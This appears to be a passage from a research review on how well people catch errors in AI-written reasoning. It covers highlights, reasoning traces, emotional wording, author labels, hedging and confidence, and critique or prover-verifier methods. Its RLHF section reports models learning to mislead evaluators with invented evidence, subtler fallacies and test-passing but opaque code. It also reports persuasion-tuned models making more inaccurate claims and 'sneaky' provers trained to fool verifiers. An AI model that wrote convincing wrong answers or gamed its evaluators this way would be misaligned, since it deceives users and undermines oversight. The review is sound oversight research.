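Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were flawed. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups, so the differences in the middle column could reflect greater suspicion rather than greater skill at spotting errors. The right-hand column is stronger evidence of skill, because a student can't find the flawed step just by being more suspicious. But the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, finding the step and response time, which is almost certainly a mistake for at least two of them.

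The result seems to contradict Lim and colleagues, who found that a simple chain worked best. But a plan adds text that readers have to check, while a diagram shows them which quantity each step depends on. Structure may help when it makes the existing steps easier to follow and hinder readers when it adds more steps. The new displays in this experiment also included a summary of the problem's numbers beside the solution, which could explain some of their success. Students rated the diagram highest for helping them identify errors, which matched their performance in this experiment.

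Highlighting did harm in the other experiment. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), a model highlighted facts in a question in different colours and used the same colours wherever its answer drew on those facts. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers, with or without the colours, and had at most two minutes per answer.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
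| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Because half the answers in the pool were wrong, this experiment can measure how well participants told right answers from wrong ones. That ability, measured as *d′*, fell from about 1.4 to 1.1 with highlights. If the two groups were about the same size, the drop in rejected wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors, while the rise in accepted right answers is less than one. Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve accuracy in practice because models are usually right. On their figures, that holds only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time, and it depends on the rise in accepted right answers, which is the less certain of the two effects.

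The highlights show that an answer uses facts from the question, but not that it uses them correctly. If a model wrongly calculated Anna's apples as 5 × 2 = 10, the 5 and the 2 would still have the same highlight colours as in the question. The matching colours could make the bad step look well supported, especially to someone in a hurry.

The highlighted text in Zhou and colleagues' experiment had no such effect, perhaps because students read it step by step without a time limit and soon learned to expect mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning increased overreliance but highlighting had no significant effect on it. The effect of highlighting therefore seems to depend on what the colours mark and how carefully people read.

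### Full traces and summaries

If summaries hide mistakes, the companies' choice to show summaries could matter a lot. Palod and colleagues tested both full traces and summaries in their experiment with exam problems. The full traces came from DeepSeek R1, a model that shows its raw reasoning, and another model summarised them. The acceptance rates below are approximate because two tables in the paper differ slightly.

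| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% | – |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are persuasive but not informative, and that only arguments on both sides improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this contrast. Full traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points, barely changed acceptance of wrong ones, and led to the same number of correct judgements as the two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments do seem better at helping people avoid wrong answers. The groups were so small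 that chance could easily produce the four-point difference between full traces and summaries.

Participants rated whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Full traces got the lowest rating despite tying for the highest accuracy. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) likewise found that people rated R1's raw traces as harder to understand and more effortful than summaries or explanations, but it didn't test whether they could find errors. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, when people rated a full trace as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Perhaps a trace is sometimes hard to follow because its reasoning is bad, and a summary that tidies it up would remove that clue.

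### What a larger experiment would need

To test length properly, researchers would write each argument at several lengths, plant the same error in every version, and randomly decide which version each person sees. Friedman and colleagues propose something similar, with outputs of 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information. Lengthening an argument by adding steps, rather than just words, would need a separate comparison because it gives readers more to check. Recording reading time would help show whether people miss errors in long text because they skim it.

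An experiment would need about 390 independent judgements of flawed arguments per version to reliably distinguish a 50% detection rate from a 60% one. Lim and colleagues had about 25 for most formats. Such an experiment would also need dozens of different arguments, so that no single one could decide the result, and as many sound arguments as flawed ones.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a single chain of reasoning about a moral situation presented in a picture and text, so nobody could compare versions or learn to expect errors. The researchers left some chains intact and altered others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error".

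| Chain of reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

The 30-point gap between missing steps and contradictions is larger than any effect of highlights or diagrams in the experiments above, so a comparison of layouts could easily go wrong if the layouts contain different errors. Some people may have noticed a missing step without considering it a factual or logical error, which would exaggerate the gap. But missing steps were also the most common fault Park and colleagues found in unaltered reasoning from six models, and neither Lim and colleagues nor Friedman and colleagues included any among their planted errors. Missing steps would be especially important in a test of summaries, because a summary leaves out steps by design and its readers can't tell whether a missing step was also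 missing from the original reasoning.

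## Experiments that vary emotion, expressed confidence and author labels

Readers respond to emotional wording, author labels and expressed confidence, even though none of these affects whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In experiments, the label "written by a human" reduced people's ability to spot flaws the most, while "written by AI" barely reduced it. Emotional wording made fallacies somewhat harder to recognise. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" strongly affect whether people accept an answer, but readers can't learn much from them because LLMs use them too rarely, and too often about right answers.

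### Emotional wording

Chen and colleagues started with 200 short fallacious arguments from educational material, 40 for each of five types of fallacy. LLMs then wrote four emotional versions of each argument, meant to evoke anger, disgust, enjoyment, fear, sadness or surprise. The LLMs used three techniques: loaded words, which changed only the word choice, imagery, which added a vivid descriptive sentence, and storytelling, which added a personal anecdote.

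| Technique | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded words | Being overweight leads to a shortened lifespan because it's unhealthy. | Being sadly overweight leads to a heartbreakingly shortened lifespan because it's tragically unhealthy. |
| Imagery | More and more people keep ferrets, so ferrets must make wonderful pets. | The same argument, then an invitation to imagine watching them play, "their little bodies twisting and turning with pure delight". |

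The change doesn't make the premise about popularity support the conclusion about ferrets any better. But the new sentence also adds a reason of sorts, since being fun to watch counts in favour of a pet. A reader who stops calling the argument *ad populum* may be responding to that reason rather than to the emotion.

Three online workers judged each of the 1,000 arguments, picking one of the five fallacies or "none". They recognised about 91% of the originals and 86% of the emotional versions as fallacious. If each argument counts as one independent judgement, that drop is about two standard errors, so it is probably real but could be very small. The F1 score for naming the right fallacy fell further, from 0.563 to an average of about 0.48. There were no sound arguments for comparison, so either drop could just mean that workers were more lenient towards emotional arguments, whether fallacious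 or not.

Chen and colleagues single out loaded words as the most harmful technique, and they were for three of the four LLMs. On average, though, storytelling did just as much harm (an F1 of 0.468, against 0.473 for loaded words and 0.505 for imagery). This also counts against their suggestion that emotion hides a fallacy best when it is spread through the argument instead of added at the end. Their evidence is that versions with more added words tended to do less harm, but storytelling added the most words, about 25 on average compared with 5 for loaded words, and the correlation rests on only about eight groups of arguments.

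In a preliminary check, people judged the emotion in the LLMs' text to be different from the intended one 74% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore asked the workers which emotion they felt most strongly, and compared performance according to their answers.

| Emotion the reader felt | F1 for naming the fallacy | Difference from no emotion | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.528 | +0.091 | 0.16 |
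| Anger | 0.501 | +0.064 | 0.21 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | +0.027 | 0.60 |
| Disgust | 0.461 | +0.024 | 0.66 |
| None | 0.437 | – | – |
| Sadness | 0.337 | −0.100 | 0.054 |
| Fear | 0.283 | −0.154 | 0.023 |

Readers who felt afraid or sad did worst, but this doesn't show that fear makes people miss fallacies. Missing the fallacy could have caused the fear, because someone who accepts an argument that something terrible will happen has more reason to be afraid than someone who spots the flaw. Frightening arguments may also contain fallacies that are harder to name. Chen and colleagues compared all 21 pairs of categories, so a few *p*-values below 0.05 could arise by chance.

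The emotional versions were rated only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. Workers gave 59% of the arguments the lowest possible rating, "not convincing at all". These textbook fallacies apparently persuaded few people with or without emotional wording, and a more plausible argument might gain more from emotion.

### Who people think wrote the argument

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) did not find that an "AI" label made people less critical of arguments, or harsher about good and bad ones alike. The first effect seemed possible because people sometimes prefer a computer's advice to a person's, and the second because they often mark down writing and news that they think an AI produced.

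In one experiment, 505 Americans read 32 comments on news stories about fairly neutral topics. Half the comments contained a fallacy. For example, one commenter argued that fear of snakes had long kept Nepalese people alive, so they should stick to the tradition. Participants read a short introduction to fallacies and then rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5. Each participant saw either one author label on every comment or no label at all. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, so only one of the four labels was true.

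| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| Written by AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Written by human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Written by human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

People distinguished sound comments from flawed ones about as well with the "AI" label as with no label. The human labels cut the gap between the ratings of sound and flawed comments by about 70%. Ratings of sound comments stayed the same, even though they had more than a point of room to rise, which suggests that the human labels made participants less discerning rather than simply more generous.

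People judged the comments best without a label, but participants didn't notice the difference. Their confidence in their ratings of fallacious comments was between 3.8 and 3.9 out of 5 under every label. They trusted the commenter most when the label was "written by human", and they ranked human authorship among their favourite sources and no disclosure last.

Nahar and colleagues think people relaxed when they believed a human was responsible for the argument. Participants who saw either of the human labels finished about three minutes sooner, or about six seconds per comment if they saved all that time while reading. That fits the explanation, but people also move on faster when they find nothing wrong with a comment. The two mixed labels support the explanation better. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by AI, and "AI with human assistance"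 to mean AI's ideas polished by a person, so it seems to matter whose ideas they thought they were reading.

An effect this large from one line of text is surprising, and other researchers should try to reproduce it. The finding that an "AI" label makes little difference already has some support. Nahar and colleagues cite Gallegos and colleagues (2026), who found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. It is less clear why no label had the same effect as an "AI" label. Perhaps people now suspect that any unsigned comment online came from an AI. If so, a rule requiring labels on AI text could backfire, because readers might start to assume that all unlabelled text is human-written.

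Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three LLMs. The table compares the gap between the ratings of sound and fallacious comments.

| Judge | Smallest gap under any label | Largest gap under any label |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.42 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.17 | 1.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.78 |

The labels made no significant difference to any of the models, which was the models' main advantage over people. Nahar and colleagues also describe the models as generally stricter than people, but that doesn't mean they were better at telling fallacious comments from sound ones. Claude rated fallacious comments low, at about 2.2, but it rated sound ones only about 2.9. People who saw no label had a larger gap between their ratings of the two kinds of comment than any of the models did. This raw gap is a rougher measure than *d′* because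 it ignores how much the ratings vary.

People and models also made different mistakes. People were most lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, which present only two options when there are more. The models were most lenient towards arguments that something is good because it is natural or traditional. Each could therefore catch some fallacies that the other would miss, though newer models may have different weaknesses.

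### How people respond to hedging

An LLM can express doubt by hedging, which means softening a statement with words such as "possibly" or "I'm not sure". Readers take these phrases seriously. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by each of dozens of phrases. Here are five of them:

| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
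|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's... | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's... | 52% |
| I would answer it's... | 68% |
| I'm pretty certain it's... | 80% |
| I am certain it's... | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. That is enough to make the difference between 4% and 96% meaningful, but the difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" may not mean much.

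Relying less on AI helps only if people stop relying on its wrong answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had given in 2023, half of which were right. For two groups, the researchers added hedges to a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Everyone could search the web.

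The last two columns estimate how often people accepted the AI's right and wrong answers, based on the agreement and accuracy rates in the first two. If *A* is the share of questions on which people agreed with the AI and *C* is the share they got right, they accepted *A* + *C* − 0.5 of its right answers and *A* − *C* + 0.5 of its wrong ones. These formulas work because half the AI's answers were right and every question had two possible answers. The estimates are approximate because the agreement and accuracy rates come from separate statistical models.

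| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 95% | 67% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 98% | 52% |
| General hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 96% | 60% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 83% | 34% |

First-person hedges made people more discerning. People who saw them accepted far fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones, whereas a general loss of trust would have lowered acceptance of both. The general hedges had a similar but weaker effect that could be due to chance.

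The hedges were random, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. They probably worked by getting people to check. In the group with first-person hedges, people said they had used their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Their accuracy was almost the same on both, at 76% and 74%, so seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with every answer. The group with no AI nearly always searched the web and did at least as well as any other group. In this experiment, hedging mostly undid the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time.

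First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future, which gives companies that want repeat users a reason to leave the hedges out.

### Whether expressed confidence tracks accuracy

Random hedges can prompt readers to check an answer, but good hedges should also show which answers need checking. For that, the confidence they express must discriminate, meaning it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Good calibration, where answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, is not enough. If a model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer with 60% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help readers find its mistakes.

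Researchers usually measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If the scores follow two equally wide bell curves, it relates to the sensitivity index by

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

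where Φ is the inverse of *z* and turns a point on the standard bell curve into the proportion below it.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's internal confidence, a probability it computes but users normally don't see, with the confidence that readers take from its text. Participants saw a question and the model's explanation of its answer, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

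| Model and questions | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had a *d′* of about 0.9 to 1.1, and the readers 0.3 to 0.4. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The ordinary explanations evidently didn't give readers most of the useful information in the models' internal probabilities.

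In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models open with a statement of confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and varied the length of the explanation. Both affected readers' confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". This is firmer evidence about length than Friedman and colleagues' study of short, medium and long outputs, because different people saw the same question with explanations of different lengths.

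Changing the expressed confidence sometimes changed the reasoning too. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it gave the reason that the carts might move in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. When told to sound sure and be brief, it wrote that collisions conserve velocity, but they conserve momentum. A reader who knows some physics could lose confidence in the hedged answer because of its bad reasoning rather than the hedge. The versions with no explanation avoid this problem.

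Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. Readers' confidence was better calibrated in these cases than with ordinary explanations, and it better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, said in its announcement of the findings that training could make LLMs convey uncertainty in this way. That is plausible, but the researchers selected the matching cases afterwards and never gave anyone a whole session of well-matched answers. People might respond differently once they learned that the hedges were reliable.

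Without such matching, the hedges that LLMs produce are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which gives an AUC of only 0.56. Hedges were worth noticing, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, but 40% of unhedged answers were also wrong, so the absence of a hedge meant little.

The same study included questions that left out necessary context, such as who or what they were about. The models often guessed, and got 52% of those answers wrong. They mentioned the missing context or stated what they were assuming in only 5.7% of their answers. An unstated assumption is worse than a missing "perhaps" for someone checking an argument, because they may not realise there is a premise to question.

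Asking a model to state its confidence as a number doesn't necessarily help. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that Harsha and colleagues (2023) found LLMs' average stated confidence in their step-by-step explanations was 94%, regardless of the explanations' quality. The probabilities that Cohen and colleagues showed beside law-school questions had a similar fault. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* also cites Jackson and colleagues (2025), who found that LLMs were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when a reader may most need them. According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), other researchers have found that hedging words don't reliably match a model's certainty, and that readers may take them to express a different level of certainty from the model's.

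Even a model that reported its internal confidence faithfully would miss many of its mistakes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports AUCs of about 0.70 to 0.85 for various confidence signals on realistic factual questions. At that level, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

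To see what this means for hedging, suppose readers accept 80% of unhedged answers and 30% of hedged ones, and don't check anything themselves.

| Pattern of hedging | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| As in *Wrong with Confidence* | 24.7% | 11.1% | 68% | 74% | 0.2 |
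| Following a signal with an AUC of 0.77 | 70% | 30% | 45% | 65% | 0.5 |

The hedges that models produced make readers slightly more discerning and somewhat less trusting of everything. Better hedges would make readers considerably more discerning, but would also lead them to reject more right answers. That didn't happen in the experiment by Kim and colleagues because people could look things up, so a hedge led some of them to search for the answer when they might otherwise have guessed.

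### Showing doubt about steps and words

One hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram of the main claim and the points for and against it, each with its own uncertainty. A fourth saw the words of the answer shaded red, with darker shading for words the model rated less probable. The wording of the answers was the same for all four groups.

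| Uncertainty shown for | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.7% | 82.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 55.1% | 76.6% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 51.9% | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 57.3% | 88.6% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. The coloured words made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The diagram made people check less. They clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty display, and did fewer web searches. They were no less accurate, so the extra checking by people who saw no display doesn't seem to have helped accuracy much on these questions.

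Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that the scores were too overconfident to be useful, and they deliberately didn't select answers with good scores. Their participants were also already cautious, which may help explain why the results differ from those of Kim and colleagues. The screen included a search panel, and people said they had used the internet for about half the questions even when no uncertainty was shown. In the 2024 experiment, the figure was 19% for people who saw answers without hedges, so there was more room for a hedge to prompt a search.

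The coloured words may also have misled people because a word's probability reflects how predictable the wording is. "Big" can get a low probability just because "large" would fit equally well. A bad inference can also be written in predictable words. For example, the claim that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity because one bill failed wrongly generalises from one bill to all government action, but it may contain no improbable word to colour red.

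## Experiments with models trained to convince and models set to criticise

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided how the AI would present its answers. An ordinary chatbot's style comes largely from its training, which can teach it to sound right without anyone intending it to mislead. But researchers have also trained models to write solutions that are easy to check, and have had models criticise an answer or argue against each other in front of a person.

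### How ratings can reward a convincing style

Developers train most chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a chatbot's answers or pick the better of two. Having people rate every answer the chatbot writes during training would be too slow and expensive, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's ratings. Developers then repeatedly adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

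The trouble is that people approve of some wrong answers. Suppose the LLM is right with probability *p*, and that people approve a share *a* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. Then

$$\text{approval} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Training can raise people's approval of a model's answers by making the model right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. If the model is right half the time and people approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, overall approval is 60%. Raising the model's accuracy by 10 points would increase overall approval to 64%, while raising approval of its wrong answers by 10 points instead would increase it to 65%.

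The reward for accuracy depends on *a* − *b*, which measures how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. If they can't tell them apart at all, only style affects the model's reward.

### Wrong answers that people approve more often

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test of whether RLHF leads models to mislead human readers. They used RLHF to train two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, and had people judge each model's output from before and after the training.

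For the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw the passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice and its argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

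| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

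The models themselves became hardly any more accurate. An error rate of 58.5% on questions with two options is worse than tossing a coin. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words), too much to read in three minutes, so people had to rely partly on the argument. People used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, so they didn't become careless.

Before RLHF, bad arguments were often easy to spot, for example because they defended answer A at the start and answer B by the end. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent, their invented evidence looked more authoritative and their causal fallacies were subtler. The trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the students' tests. Unlike the models instructed to write deceptive explanations, these models were not told to deceive. A version rewarded for actual correctness misled people far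 less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the faulty reward was the cause.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect may come from major bugs in the set-up. The training code cut the reading passages to about a tenth of their length, which left 86–88% of the examples without enough information to settle the question. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the passage, so it could not reward correctness. As a result, *a* and *b* were about equal, and the language model could learn little except a convincing style.

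Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the reading task with general chatbot preferences. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer LLM and had it reason before answering. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy was barely better than guessing, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. That pattern therefore depends on the model or the prompts as well as on the missing text.

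They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Their criticism of the programming task is milder. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators don't have time to check everything either. That is a reasonable justification for limiting what the reward model sees, but a weaker one for limiting the model that writes the answers, since a chatbot can normally read the document it is asked about. The human results still show that a model can learn to fool readers who are trying hard, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

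*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found similar problems in text written after RLHF. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, it also greatly increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). These are measurements of the text and don't establish whether readers noticed.

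### Persuasion by volume of facts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger set of experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive when it is meant to persuade. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 LLMs, which tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

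The LLMs followed one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the listener's moral values. The most effective instruction, to provide plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3-point shift. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

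The instruction to use facts made the most persuasive models less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims under other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

In the conditions that combined everything found to increase persuasion, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9 across all conditions.

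The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the models were persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the total number of claims was taken into account.

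Training had similar effects. When a reward model chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates, open-source LLMs moved opinions by another 2.3 points, and their share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also about 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not said what it changed, but the comparison suggests that a routine update can make a chatbot both more persuasive and less accurate.

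These experiments measured changes of opinion, not the ability to spot flaws, and someone who changes their mind after hearing good evidence hasn't made a mistake. But the number of claims may still affect how well people spot flaws. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, so in a conversation of average length a reader would have had about 20 seconds for each. That is hardly enough time to consider whether a claim is true, let alone whether it supports the conclusion.

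Instructing an AI to use facts changes more than the number of claims it makes, so this can't isolate the effect of that number. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), limited how much the AI could write, and the AI's advantage over expert human persuaders disappeared. The number of claims also predicted which of the humans were more persuasive. Limiting the AI's output removes words as well as claims, but the result makes it more likely that much of the AI's persuasiveness comes from the volume of what it writes.

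### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Rewarding a model only for right answers can make its reasoning harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model this way on school maths problems. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

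Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The verifier first learns to score solutions by how likely they are to be correct. The prover then plays one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it has to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it has to write incorrect ones that do. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training for the next round, so that the same trick stops working. The version that worked best rewarded the prover as follows:

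$$R = \begin{cases} s\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *V*′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that problem and role. The sign *s* is +1 if the solution is correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role, and −1 otherwise. A helpful prover that makes a mistake therefore gets a lower reward the more convincing the mistake is, whereas RLHF would reward a convincing mistake.

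To see whether people benefited too, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements. Half the solutions were correct, so greater suspicion alone could not have raised accuracy. Over the rounds of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more quickly and more accurately. By the end they did as well as with the original model's solutions, even though the prover solved many more problems than that model had. However, the prover achieved only about half the improvement that comes from rewarding correct answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

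In one sneaky solution, the well-hidden flaw is a single division error. The problem is how two flatmates should split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, when a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons, so each flatmate pays $100. The correct result is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each pays $75. People seemed to get worse at judging sneaky solutions in later rounds, but this comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could also explain the decline.

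The method requires problems with known answers, which rules out most political or moral arguments. It also depends on the verifier's size. A verifier that was far too small made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to solutions that were hard for people to follow. It would be useful to know whether readers still benefit when they have more than 45 seconds.

A later version, described in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), is designed to avoid the tax by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. Accuracy did not suffer and the solutions seemed clearer, but the paper leaves measuring clarity with people to future work.

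### Criticism from a model

A critique points out a specific flaw in a text, so it gives readers the same kind of hint as AI-framed questioning, but as a statement. OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries (Saunders et al., 2022). *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws much more often when they saw these critiques. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of solutions with marked errors, puts the increase in flaws found at about 50%.

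However, that gain is only in the hit rate, and a critic can also invent flaws in sound text. How much this matters depends on how common flaws are. Suppose a critic correctly identifies the flaw in 80% of flawed arguments and invents one in 20% of sound arguments.

| Arguments that are flawed | Criticisms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |

A critic that is very useful for a batch of poor arguments will be mostly wrong about a batch of good ones. Experimenters who plant flaws in half their materials will therefore get a more favourable impression of critics than people who use them on mostly sound text. Actual rates will vary by critic, but the accuracy of the fallacy-finding browser extension *Iffy-Or-Not* was roughly in this range.

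As with explanations of wrong answers, invented faults should do less harm when readers can check them using only what is on the screen.

A person can also review criticism instead of the answer. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), an LLM answered 46.1% of mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam correctly, and people scored lower on their own. People reached 53.1% when they critiqued the LLM's answers and 56.3% when they critiqued critiques. These percentages are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests about 128 judgements each, so the seven-point lead over the LLM from critiquing answers is only about one standard error.

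Help from the model that wrote the answer may be less useful. In one of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people researched GPT-4's long answers online, and some also got guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. The paper concludes that it is hard to give meaningful help to people who already have an answer from an AI they know is usually right.

### Two models arguing in front of a person

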